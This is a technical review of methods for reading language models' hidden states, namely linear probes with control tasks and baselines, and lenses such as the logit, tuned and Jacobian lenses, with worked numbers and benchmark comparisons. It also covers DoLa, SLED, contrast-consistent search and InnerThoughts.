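Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that depends on the reader. They start with a family V of permitted readers, such as all linear probes. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest cross-entropy loss that any reader in the family can achieve when it sees X. H_V(Y) is the lowest loss without seeing X. The usable information is the difference:

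I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

On a balanced YES-or-NO task, a predictor with no input does best by giving each answer a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69 nats. If the best linear probe has a loss of 0.25 nats, the hidden state has 0.44 nats of linearly usable information about the answer.

Processing can increase usable information. Suppose the answer is YES when exactly one of two statements is true, and a hidden state records the statements as a and b, with 1 for true and 0 for false. If all four combinations are equally common, the best linear probe assigns YES a probability of 50% in every case, so the usable information is zero. If a later layer adds the product ab to the hidden state, a linear probe can get every case right, because a + b − 2ab is 1 when the answer is YES and 0 when it is NO. The layer added no information in the ordinary sense, because a and b already determined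 the answer. Xu and colleagues give the more extreme example of decryption, which makes a message readable without adding to its content.

Later layers can also make an answer harder to decode, for instance by mixing it with information needed to predict the next token, so a probe on an intermediate layer can beat one on the last layer. Claims about what a model "knows" therefore depend on which probes are allowed. Villuri and colleagues count only what a linear probe can predict. A more powerful probe would find more, but it could also compute more of the answer itself.

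### A probe that solves the task itself

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure how much a probe can learn on its own. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to label each word's part of speech, with 45 possible tags, from the hidden states of ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe could learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

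A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The larger probe was barely more accurate but much better at memorising, so its extra accuracy is poor evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units lowered control accuracy to 80.6% and barely changed real accuracy, which was 97.2%. Training on fewer examples or penalising large weights could also raise selectivity. Dropout, a popular method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did not reliably raise it.

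Selectivity can also change how layers compare. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer scored 97.2% and its second 96.6%, but the second had higher selectivity, at 31.4 points against 26.0. The first layer may have its small lead only because word identity is easier to read there. Comparing an intermediate layer with the last one could mislead in the same way.

When each prompt has a single label, control tasks need to be adapted so that the random labels follow something the training and test sets share, such as the subject area. If every logic problem had its own random label, every probe would score about 50%, because no problem appears in both sets.

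The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* predict whether copying a hidden state from a chain of reasoning into the model will recover the correct answer. States from earlier in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, which tests how well a probe can use position alone. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which keeps the link between position and label but breaks any other link between the states and their labels. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the shuffled control, so they must detect more than position. The average margin in AUC was 0.284 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 for Qwen2.5-7B.

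When the real labels can be predicted from a shortcut, a probe that relies on the shortcut can be highly selective, because random labels break the link to the shortcut as well as to the property being probed. The reasoning probes of Sahoo and colleagues, which had learned to recognise benchmark layouts, could well have passed a selectivity test. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that a model's hidden states encode the property, which goes too far in such cases.

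Low selectivity can also be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a probe that works through a prompt instead of a separate classifier. The probe scored 74.5% on a part-of-speech control task, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe explains success on random labels, since the hidden states may help too. A control-task score therefore measures the probe and the hidden states together.

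Some random-label tests don't measure a probe's capacity, because they score the probe on real labels instead of the random ones it was trained on. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which of four options DeepSeek-R1 would eventually choose, using hidden states from part of its reasoning. A probe that used attention to combine many positions reached 88.0%, while a linear probe on single positions reached 31.9%, where chance was about 28%. As a control, they trained the attention probe on random labels, and it predicted the model's real answers only 28.2% of the time. They concluded that the original probe was reading information and not doing extra computation.

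The control doesn't support that conclusion, because it scored the random-label probe against the real answers, which the probe had no chance to learn. Even a probe capable of solving every question would have failed. The result helps rule out errors such as answers leaking into the evaluation. A control in the style of Hewitt and Liang would instead score the probe on random labels that follow a learnable rule. Without one, the attention probe's large lead could come from combining positions, greater capacity, or both.

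Baeumel and colleagues trained small transformers on three-digit addition with the digits reversed, so the models had to output the units digit first. At the equals sign, a model did not yet need to have computed the tens or hundreds digit. But in models that read each number as one token and wrote the sum digit by digit, a probe with 64 hidden units predicted both later digits better than chance at layers 1 and 2. It did not do so at layer 3, the last layer, and a linear probe did not show the same pattern. Baeumel and colleagues conclude, probably correctly, that the larger probe was doing part of the addition itself.

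This is plausible, since attention can carry both input numbers to the equals sign, where a nonlinear probe could add them. But the signal's disappearance at layer 3 doesn't prove it, because the model could have computed something about the later digits and then overwritten the result. The linear probe's failure doesn't prove it either, because the model could have stored the digits in a nonlinear form.

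Another control is to train the same probe on a network with random weights. An untrained network still mixes and transforms its input, and Garg cites earlier work in which probes on random encoders were highly accurate. If the probe scores as well on the untrained network as on the trained one, its score is not evidence of anything the model learned in training.

### Shortcuts in the text

A probe can also succeed because the answer is predictable from the prompt's text. The usual control is to train a classifier on the text alone. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) does this for probes that detect unsafe prompts. It fits a logistic regression to the word counts in each prompt, with rare words given more weight (TF-IDF). It also tries word pairs, short runs of characters and prompt length, and compares the probe with the best of these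 classifiers.

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) used similar baselines for probes that predict, before a model starts writing, whether it will solve a problem. The table gives the average AUC on three sets of maths problems. "Majority of five" means the model answers each problem five times and its most common answer is graded.

| Model and setting | Linear probe | Word counts | Question length |
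|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, greedy | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, greedy | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, greedy | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, majority of five | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, majority of five, low reasoning | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, majority of five, high reasoning | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The probe usually does clearly better, but for Qwen2.5-1.5B with greedy decoding, question length was a better predictor than the hidden states. Word counts also predicted well on coding problems, reaching 0.86 for one model, compared with 0.91 for the best probe on any model.

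A probe's lead depends heavily on what it predicts. On Qwen3-1.7B, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports that a probe for telling refusals from wrong answers beat the best of four baselines by 7.4 points. A probe for correct answers led by only 2.4 points, which was within the variation between test folds. One of the four baselines also used the question writer's estimate of each question's difficulty, which made it harder to beat.

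Garg calls the text-only score a floor and measures how much of the remaining room a probe uses:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the best score possible from the full input. Garg used this ceiling to evaluate published probes that detect whether a statement is true. On statements comparing two numbers, a text-only classifier was 97% to 99% accurate, so a probe could barely improve on it. But when both methods were trained on the number statements and tested on Spanish–English translations, the text-only classifier fell to 49% and the probes reached 97%. With a ceiling of 100%, the probes closed 94% of the gap between the text-only classifier's score and the ceiling.

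A text-only classifier that matches a probe doesn't prove that the probe uses the same cues. Garg found that a text-only classifier predicted users' age, gender, education and economic status with 92% to 98% accuracy, about as well as probes on Llama-2-Chat. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal those traits, so the test can't show whether the model represents them.

Two other studies make the shortcut less useful. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tests whether probes can identify the capabilities a request requires, using 220 requests with misleading wording. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B were 79.1% accurate, while two of the stronger text baselines were about 62% accurate. In response to earlier evidence that short word sequences detect malicious prompts about as well as probes do, *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) uses probes to detect a safety classifier's mistakes instead.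 In all six tests, the probes' detection rate on unsafe items the classifier had missed was at least 21.6 percentage points higher than a text baseline's.

If the probe is applied to an answer the model has already written, the baseline should use that answer too. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), word counts from Gemma 3 12B's replies predicted sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) almost as well as a probe did, with an AUC within 0.01 to 0.03 of the probe's. Villuri and colleagues had Qwen3-4B write out logical conclusions, then tried to predict which were correct. Ten features of the written answer, such as its length and completeness, gave an AUC of 0.947, versus 0.818 for the hidden states. Incorrect answers were often just fragments, which could be spotted from the text alone.

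The text baseline also needs to be trained on as many labels as the probe. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), the AUC of a word-count classifier for toxic text rose from 0.836 with 500 labels to 0.904 with about 5,000. A probe with an AUC of 0.88 would score higher than the first classifier but lower than the second.

Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's can hide what the hidden state adds. Both might be 80% accurate but make different mistakes, so combining them would do better than either alone. *Conditional probing* (2021) handles this by training two probes on the baseline features, one with the hidden state added and one with zeros in its place. The difference between their losses measures the extra usable information in the hidden state.

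A probe can find shortcuts that a text-only classifier misses, so it also helps to test the probe on whole groups of problems held out from training, as Villuri and colleagues did with their 30 logical structures. A cue that works only within one structure then doesn't help on the test. Villuri and colleagues also resampled whole structures when they estimated uncertainty, because problems with the same structure tend to succeed or fail together. Holding out groups doesn't control for a shortcut that appears in every group, such as an odd-sounding negation in the invalid conclusions. Catching that kind of shortcut requires a text baseline or a test with the premises removed.

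### Choosing the layer on the test set

An experimenter who tries every layer and reports the best test score benefits from luck. Suppose the test has 250 items and the probe's true accuracy is 45% at every layer. The standard error of each measured accuracy is

√(0.45 × 0.55 / 250) ≈ 0.031

or 3.1 percentage points. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the ten layers had independent errors, the best would therefore measure about 49.8%, a gain of 4.8 points from luck alone.

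Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so their probes tend to make the same mistakes, and picking the best layer inflates the score less than it would if their errors were independent. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* takes the best of 29 layers and the best of four text baselines, and warns that this selection alone could produce a lead of a couple of points. Using test scores to choose the token position, the strength of the weight penalty or the wording of the prompt causes the same problem.

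The control is to make these choices before looking at the test set. *LUMOS* (2026) picks the layer with the best AUC on a separate development set. If labels are scarce, the experimenter can split the training data again within each fold and choose the layer there. Villuri and colleagues did this for Qwen3-0.6B and selected layer 18 in all 30 folds. The AUC was within 0.001 of the one they got without the extra split, so layer selection explains almost none of that probe's lead.

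Even without this control, a large gain can be too big for the choice of layer to explain. Boppana and colleagues report the best layer's score on 528 test questions. At 88% accuracy the standard error is about 1.4 points, so choosing the best of some 60 layers could add about three points, which is small next to a lead of about 60 points over chance. But if a probe beats a calibrated margin by only two points, the choice of layer could account for the whole difference.

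### Which controls a claim needs

A deployer who wants more accurate answers can skip several of these controls, because it doesn't matter to them whether the model or the probe computed the answer. They still need to choose the layer without using the test data, test on items like those the system will receive, and compare the probe with cheaper or simpler ways to use the same labels, starting with a fitted threshold. The probe can even rely on a text shortcut if the shortcut will keep working in deployment, though a text classifier may then do the same job without the model.

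Someone who claims that the model has hidden knowledge needs all of the controls. The probe has to beat a calibrated margin and a text baseline under forced choice, and the experimenter has to show that the probe isn't solving the task itself. The last-layer comparison then shows where the knowledge is easiest to read. If a last-layer probe does just as well, the output head may still have missed something, but the verdict isn't readable only in the middle of the network. Even if the probe passes every test, the model may not use the information when it answers.

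| Possible source of the gain | Control | What a surviving gain supports |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold offset | Fit one cut-off to the logit margin | The cut-off alone doesn't explain the gain |
| Misaligned direction | Compare the AUCs of the probe and the margin | The probe ranks cases better than the head |
| Extra labels | Give the same labels to a logit regression, a retrained head and a low-rank fine-tune | The probe makes better use of the labels |
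| Fewer answer options | Use forced choice for both | The gain isn't due to format or a shorter list |
| Intermediate layer | Train the same probe on the last layer | The answer is easier to read earlier |
| Probe solves the task | Control tasks, smaller probes, untrained networks | The trained model probably did some of the work |
| Shortcuts in the text | Text-only baselines, held-out groups | The hidden states add to the text cues tested |
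| Layer chosen on test data | Choose the layer within the training folds | The gain should hold on new items of the same kind |

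## Readouts that need no task labels: the logit lens and its successors

Researchers can also read intermediate layers without task labels, so the readout can't learn the task from those labels. Most of these methods are lenses, which score every token in the vocabulary and so work on any text, not only on questions with a fixed list of answers.

Lenses often score lower than probes. *SimLens* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found that on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, a linear probe recovered the answer at much earlier layers than the simplest lens did. A lower score isn't necessarily a fault, because most lenses aren't meant to find the correct answer.

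### The logit lens

A blogger called nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It applies the model's own output head to an earlier layer:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

At layer 18 of a 28-layer model, the logit lens gives the distribution that the model would output if its last ten layers added nothing. It needs no training, and it works to some extent because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it. But *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that the method assumes the model already stores a concept along the direction it will have at the output.

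Belrose and colleagues found many cases where this assumption fails. On one prompt, the logit lens gave no sensible predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the current input token. The lens is also biased towards some tokens regardless of context. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average token probabilities differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differed by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

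These failures matter most when the logit lens finds nothing. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) used it in *The Alignment Paradox* to study factual errors that models make with at least 95% confidence. In Mistral-7B, the wrong answer's margin stayed near zero for the first 85% of the layers and then grew past 4 logits. The margin for confident correct answers followed almost the same course, so Huang and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain no early sign of an error. But the result shows only that the output head can't decode such a sign from the earlier layers. The model might represent one along other directions, where a trained probe could find it.

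### The tuned lens

The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues corrects for changing directions with a learned map for each layer:

tuned lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

Here A_ℓ is a square matrix and b_ℓ is a vector. For Qwen3-0.6B, the map for one layer would have about a million weights, compared with 155 million for a new unembedding matrix. Researchers train the map on ordinary text, leaving the model unchanged, to minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

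KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_v p(v) log(p(v) / q(v))

where p is the model's final distribution and q is the lens's. The divergence is zero when the two match. Since the target is the model's own output, nobody has to label anything.

The tuned lens predicted the final output much better than the logit lens did, including on BLOOM and GPT-Neo. It also seems to rely on much the same information as the model. Belrose and colleagues found the directions at layer 18 of Pythia 410M whose removal most changed the lens's output, then removed them from the model's hidden states. Directions with a larger effect on the lens's output also tended to have a larger effect on the model's, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

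The training target also causes the method's main weakness. A lens trained to predict the model's output can skip any intermediate steps the model takes to reach it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had to identify the planet Mars before it could complete a prompt with "red". The paper's own lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers, but the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network. In the first third of the network, nearly all the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from b_ℓ, which is the same for every input.

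### Matching the model and matching the truth

A tuned lens and a probe can give opposite answers from the same hidden state and both be right. Suppose a logic problem states that all violins are instruments and all instruments are fragile, then asks whether all fragile things are violins. The correct answer is NO, but the model will answer YES with 88% probability. The table gives the training loss for two possible readings of layer 18.

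| Reading at layer 18 | Tuned-lens loss: KL from the model's output | Probe loss: −log P(correct answer) |
|---|---|---|
| YES 88%, NO 12% | 0 | 2.12 |
| YES 10%, NO 90% | 1.67 | 0.11 |

Training pushes the lens towards the top row and the probe towards the bottom row. The lens outputs YES, which is the answer the model will give, and the probe outputs NO, which is the logically correct answer.

The same difference affects scores on whole benchmarks. On the logic problems where Qwen3-0.6B always answered YES, a perfect tuned lens would also output YES every time and score about 40 points below the layer-18 probe. That gap would come from the model's own errors, which the lens reproduced, and from whatever the probe gained from its extra labels, rather than from the lens misreading the model.

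An experimenter can check whether a lens has misread the model by comparing the lens's output with the model's, or by training a probe on the model's own answers, right or wrong, and seeing whether it predicts them better than the lens does. To test whether a layer contains the correct verdict, the experimenter should evaluate the lens's YES-minus-NO margin in the same way as the output head's, with an AUC and a cut-off fitted to the probe's training problems.

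A lens can be more accurate than the model's final answer, even though it isn't trained to be. Belrose and colleagues gave three models a few worked examples with wrong labels, then a new question about how two sentences relate. The tuned lens's accuracy peaked at about 0.40 to 0.45 at an early layer, then fell to chance by the last layer. They calibrated the answers at each layer, so a simple threshold offset is unlikely to explain the drop.

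This result is compatible with how the lens was trained. An affine map can't reproduce everything the later layers do, and the lens was trained on ordinary text, which contains few lists of deliberately wrong examples. When the later layers copied the false pattern, the lens failed to predict the model's answer and was more accurate as a result.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues designed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to show the intermediate steps that a tuned lens can skip. It replaces the later layers with a matrix that describes how a small change at layer ℓ affects the last layer, L:

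J_ℓ = average of ∂h_(L,t′) / ∂h_(ℓ,t)

J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The derivative is a Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the final state at position t′ changes when one number in the layer-ℓ state at position t changes slightly. Gurnee and colleagues average it over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, and over every position t and every t′ from t onwards. Including later positions lets the lens pick up words that the model might produce further on. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, the formula becomes the logit lens.

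A tuned lens learns which outputs usually follow from a hidden state, so it includes results that the later layers have yet to compute. The Jacobian instead measures the effect of a change too small to set off much further processing. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explains this difference in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of invited reviews.

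In one test, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 mentally while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the J-lens showed "arithmetic" at earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the final layers it switched to "edly", the rest of the word. At the same position, a perfect tuned lens would show "edly" at every layer, and a perfect probe for the answer would show "seven".

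The three lenses also rank differently depending on the test. Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of prompts that each required an unstated intermediate concept. The J-lens recovered these concepts best on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. The tuned lens came last. On the multi-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for a concept changed the output about twice as much as removing the direction either of the other lenses gave for it. But the tuned lens was best at predicting the model's next token, and the J-lens was worst through most of the network.

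That last result helps explain an apparent failure to replicate the method on GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model. The J-lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in the small version and 22 of 23 in the medium version, which agrees with the results on Claude. The J-lens was also worse at predicting tokens further ahead, which is harder to reconcile with its design. However, the test did not measure whether the J-lens recovered intermediate concepts, and both models have fewer than 400 million parameters. The method may not work on such small models, but the test doesn't contradict the main findings on Claude.

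The GPT-2 test also showed a problem with judging a lens by how it ranks tokens. With all but the largest 1% of the entries in J_ℓ set to zero, the J-lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, but its top guesses across 60 prompts were only nine different tokens, all generic filler. A lens can score well by favoring common tokens because they are often correct.

Nanda and two colleagues tested a much larger model, Qwen 3.6 27B. They reproduced the findings on multilingual prompts and spelling mistakes but not those on poetry or arithmetic, possibly because of experimental error or the model's weaker abilities. On questions that required combining two facts, swapping the J-lens direction for the final answer had more effect than swapping the one for the intermediate fact, so the test gave little evidence of a separate intermediate step.

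The J-lens can identify only concepts with single-token names, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network. It is useful for investigating what a model represents besides its answer. For example, *Silent Dissent* (2026) applies the logit lens and the J-lens to AI agents that gave in to a majority, and reports that the agents still represented their original premise. Such a reading doesn't show whether the premise was correct.

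### SimLens

SimLens keeps the remaining layers but runs them on only two positions, the first token of the prompt and the last:

[h_(L,first), h_(L,last)] = layers ℓ+1 to L applied to [h_(ℓ,first), h_(ℓ,last)]

The output head then decodes the last position as usual. Since the later layers can no longer attend to the question, SimLens can recover only information already present at the last position. The first token contains no information about the question, but models often direct much of their attention to it. Removing this token lowered accuracy by an average of 10.7 points across six tests.

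SimLens itself needs no training, but the main comparison used five models that Ma and colleagues had fine-tuned on the benchmark tasks, so task labels had already shaped the hidden states. When they tested two of the models without fine-tuning, SimLens still beat the other readouts at most layers.

Some of the largest reported gains come from an uneven comparison. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, SimLens was 84.9% accurate at layer 16 of LLaMA-7B, while reading the same layer directly gave 0.0%. Guessing "yes" or "no" would get about half the questions right. The test took the top token from the whole vocabulary as the answer, so the direct readout probably chose tokens that were neither.

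On three newer models, Ma and colleagues scored only the permitted answers. With each method at its best layer, SimLens did between 1.1 points worse and 0.7 points better than the logit lens. Its advantage was finding the answer earlier. At layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it led the logit lens by 39.6 points on ARC. An early answer lets the system stop processing the full prompt. On the two older models, this made the computation 1.15 times faster at the most accurate settings, or 1.40 times faster if accuracy could drop by up to one point.

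In one case, Llama-3.1-8B on BoolQ, both lenses beat the model's final answer. The model scored 63.0% at full depth, while the logit lens scored 71.9% at layer 29 and SimLens scored 72.1% at layer 18. About 62% of BoolQ's correct answers are "yes", so the model may have been answering "yes" to nearly everything. If so, a shift in the threshold between "yes" and "no" in the last few layers could explain why the lenses scored higher. Choosing the best layer by accuracy also requires labels, even though the lens doesn't.

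### DoLa and SLED: combining layers during generation

A lens can also influence what the model writes. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, compare the last layer's distribution with a logit-lens reading of an earlier layer, M, and favour tokens whose probability has risen:

score(v) = log p_L(v) − log p_M(v)

At each step, DoLa chooses M from a preselected range of layers, taking the layer whose distribution differs most from the last layer's. It excludes any token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability, so that a very unlikely token can't be chosen just because its probability grew from almost zero.

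DoLa relies on the idea that later layers add factual knowledge. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Washington State. An early layer gives Seattle 45% and Olympia 5%, and the last layer gives them 50% and 40%. Greedy decoding picks Seattle. DoLa's scores are log(50/45) = 0.11 for Seattle and log(40/5) = 2.08 for Olympia, so it picks Olympia.

The original tests used Meta's first LLaMA models. The table shows scores on TruthfulQA before and after adding DoLa. The open-ended score counts answers that are both truthful and informative.

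| Model | Best answer ranked first | Probability on true answers | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 25.6 → 32.2 | 40.6 → 63.8 | 26.9 → 40.8 |
| LLaMA-13B | 28.3 → 28.9 | 43.3 → 64.9 | 32.4 → 44.6 |
| LLaMA-33B | 31.7 → 30.5 | 49.5 → 62.3 | 31.7 → 49.1 |
| LLaMA-65B | 30.8 → 31.1 | 46.9 → 64.6 | 34.8 → 49.2 |

DoLa barely changed how often the three larger models ranked the best answer first. On open-ended questions, the 33B model improved because it gave informative answers more often, 92.4% of the time, up from 69.0%. Its share of truthful answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%.

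DoLa requires no training, but Chuang and colleagues used labelled validation questions to choose among two to four ranges of layers. They also compared it with Inference-Time Intervention, which changes hidden states using a linear classifier trained on labelled TruthfulQA data. With LLaMA-7B, Inference-Time Intervention did slightly better than DoLa on open-ended questions (43.5 against 40.8) but worse at ranking the best answer first (25.9 against 32.2).

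SLED, short for Self Logits Evolution Decoding, appeared in 2024. As *Decoding Uncertainty* (2025) explains, it contrasts the final logits with those from earlier layers to find knowledge that the output underexpresses. For each leading candidate, SLED checks how closely the change in logits between an earlier layer and the last matches a change that would favour that candidate. This gives a target distribution p*. SLED then moves the final logits towards it:

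new logits = final logits − α (p_L − p*)

The term in brackets is the gradient of the cross-entropy between p* and the model's output, so the update is one step of gradient descent on the logits and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Suppose the model gives two candidates 60% and 40%, while p* gives them 20% and 80%. With α = 1, the new probabilities are about 40% and 60%, so the second candidate now ranks first.

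In *LayerCake* (2025), SLED beat DoLa on all six measures reported for LLaMA-2-13B. However, SLED's settings can be chosen using task labels. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025) chose them separately for each model by searching for settings that gave good results on GSM8K, a set of maths problems with known answers.

Later tests give less reason to expect large gains on newer models. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) reproduced DoLa's improvement on TruthfulQA with the older LLaMA models and with Gemma-7B. But on FACTOR, which tests whether a model can choose the factual continuation of a text, it reports that contrasting layers made Gemma-2-2B less accurate than ordinary decoding. *PruneCD* (2025) found that DoLa often picks the earliest layer it can, where the logit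 lens gives too little information for a useful contrast.

Huang and colleagues tested DoLa and four other ways to reduce confident errors without retraining, such as prompting the model to be careful or to correct itself. None removed more than 8.3% of these errors. DoLa only considers tokens above a probability cut-off, which partly explains its result. When one token has a probability of 95%, the original setting puts the cut-off at 9.5%. Every other token has at most 5%, so DoLa must keep the model's choice. But Huang and colleagues averaged confidence over the whole answer, so some tokens in a confident answer may be uncertain enough for DoLa to change.

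DoLa also has trouble when the wrong answer emerges late. The wrong answers in Mistral-7B gained most of their lead in the last 15% of the layers, just as the correct ones did, so favouring tokens that rise late would strengthen both.

### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe to tell correct answers from incorrect ones without using labels or the model's own answers as targets. Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). The experimenter writes each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", so that exactly one version is correct, and saves a hidden state for each. To stop the probe from simply detecting the added word, the experimenter subtracts the average "yes" state from each "yes" state and the average "no" state from each "no" state.

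The probe gives each version a score between 0 and 1, and training minimises

loss = (p_yes + p_no − 1)² + min(p_yes, p_no)²

The squared sum pushes the two scores to add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The other term discourages the probe from scoring both at 0.5. Scores of 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25, while scores of 0.95 and 0.05 have a loss of 0.0025. Swapping 0.95 and 0.05 leaves the loss unchanged, so the experimenter still has to decide which end of the scale means "true".

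Across six models and ten datasets, CCS was on average four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. So a probe trained without labels can be more accurate than the output head.

However, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that properties other than truth can also minimize the loss. A probe can use any property that some questions have and others lack, such as mentioning a banana. It scores the "yes" version 1 and the "no" version 0 when the question mentions a banana, and does the reverse when it doesn't. The two scores always add up to 1 and are never uncertain, so the loss is zero, although the probe has learned nothing about the answer. A linear probe can do this if the hidden states combine the two features (the mention of a banana and the "yes" or "no") in a suitable way.

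This happened in their experiments. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of film-review prompts, using the same word in both versions of each pair. CCS often learned to detect which word had been added rather than whether the review was positive. When the prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probe often learned to detect her opinion.

High accuracy on a labelled test is still evidence that CCS has found something related to truth on that dataset. But without labels, the experimenter can't tell whether CCS has found truth or some other prominent feature. Someone with enough labels to check could also use them to train an ordinary probe.

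### A fair comparison for each method

The training target determines which comparison is fair. The table includes an ordinary probe for reference.

| Method | Trained on | Output space | Question it answers | Fair comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Nothing | Whole vocabulary | What would the output head produce from this layer? | The model's final distribution |
| Tuned lens | The model's final distributions on ordinary text | Whole vocabulary | What final output does this layer predict? | The model's final distribution on new text |
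| Jacobian lens | No training; averages derivatives over ordinary text | Whole vocabulary | Which words does this state make more likely, now or later? | Other lenses, on prompts with a known intermediate concept |
| SimLens | Nothing | Whole vocabulary, read for a one-token answer | What answer can the remaining layers produce from two positions? | The logit lens at the same layer, with forced choice for both |
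| DoLa and SLED | Nothing, though labelled data often sets their options | Whole vocabulary | Does contrasting layers improve the next token? | Ordinary decoding on questions not used to choose the settings |
| Contrast-consistent search | Pairs of opposite answers, without labels | Two answers | Which feature gives opposite, confident scores to each pair? | The model's calibrated answers and a labelled probe, on the same questions |
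| Ordinary probe | Correct answers | A fixed list of answers | How well can this layer predict the correct answer? | A matched baseline with the same labels |

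## Benchmark comparisons of trained probes with the model's own answers

Researchers often test a probe by training it on a benchmark's labelled questions, then comparing its accuracy on the test questions with the model's own. The model sees no labels, or only a few in its prompt, so any advantage in the probe's accuracy can come from the labels, from a new readout or from the earlier layers. Chételat and colleagues ran enough baselines with their method, InnerThoughts, to estimate how much each adds.

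### Splitting the gain in InnerThoughts

The model was Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers and hidden states of 8,192 numbers. Each prompt contained a question, its lettered options and the word "Answer:". The model had to choose one of the letters.

The probe is a small network that reads the last position's state after every layer, a total of 655,360 numbers. It compresses each layer's state to 32 numbers, using the same weights for every layer. It then mixes the 80 layers into eight combinations and converts the resulting 256 numbers into a score for each answer. For five options, the probe has about 264,000 weights, compared with 3.3 million for a linear probe on all the layers.

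The table gives accuracy in percent. For the logits, the last hidden state and the last ten layers, it shows the better of a logistic regression and a small network. QLoRA is a memory-saving form of low-rank fine-tuning.

| Dataset | Model's own answer | Answer logits | Last hidden state | Last ten layers | All layers | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 36.5 | 37.1 | 44.1 | 45.5 | 47.2 | 48.5 |
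| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 82.2 | 83.6 | 85.1 | 84.9 | 87.2 | 95.5 |
| LogiQA (logical reasoning) | 64.3 | 64.5 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 66.6 | 69.3 |
| CosmosQA (everyday inference) | 78.4 | 79.7 | 79.9 | 80.0 | 80.3 | 90.7 |
| MedMCQA (medicine) | 83.6 | 83.8 | 83.9 | 83.7 | 84.0 | 89.8 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 73.9 | 73.8 | 73.7 | 73.9 | 74.1 | 75.0 |

On AQuA, InnerThoughts beat the model's own answers by 10.8 points. Fitting a classifier to the five answer logits gained only 0.6 points, so a bias towards certain letters explains very little of the improvement. Using the whole last hidden state added another 7.0 points, the nine layers before it added 1.4, and the remaining 70 added 1.7. About 70% of the gain therefore required no intermediate layers.

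The best classifier on the last state was linear, while the best on ten layers was a network. If all the steps use networks, the pattern is similar, with gains of 0.6, 6.4, 2.1 and 1.7 points. The networks that read hidden states have almost equal numbers of weights, so the extra layers didn't help just by making the probe larger.

The 7-point gain could come from bypassing a misaligned output head or from what the new classifier learned from its 68,226 labelled problems. None of the baselines distinguishes between these two explanations.

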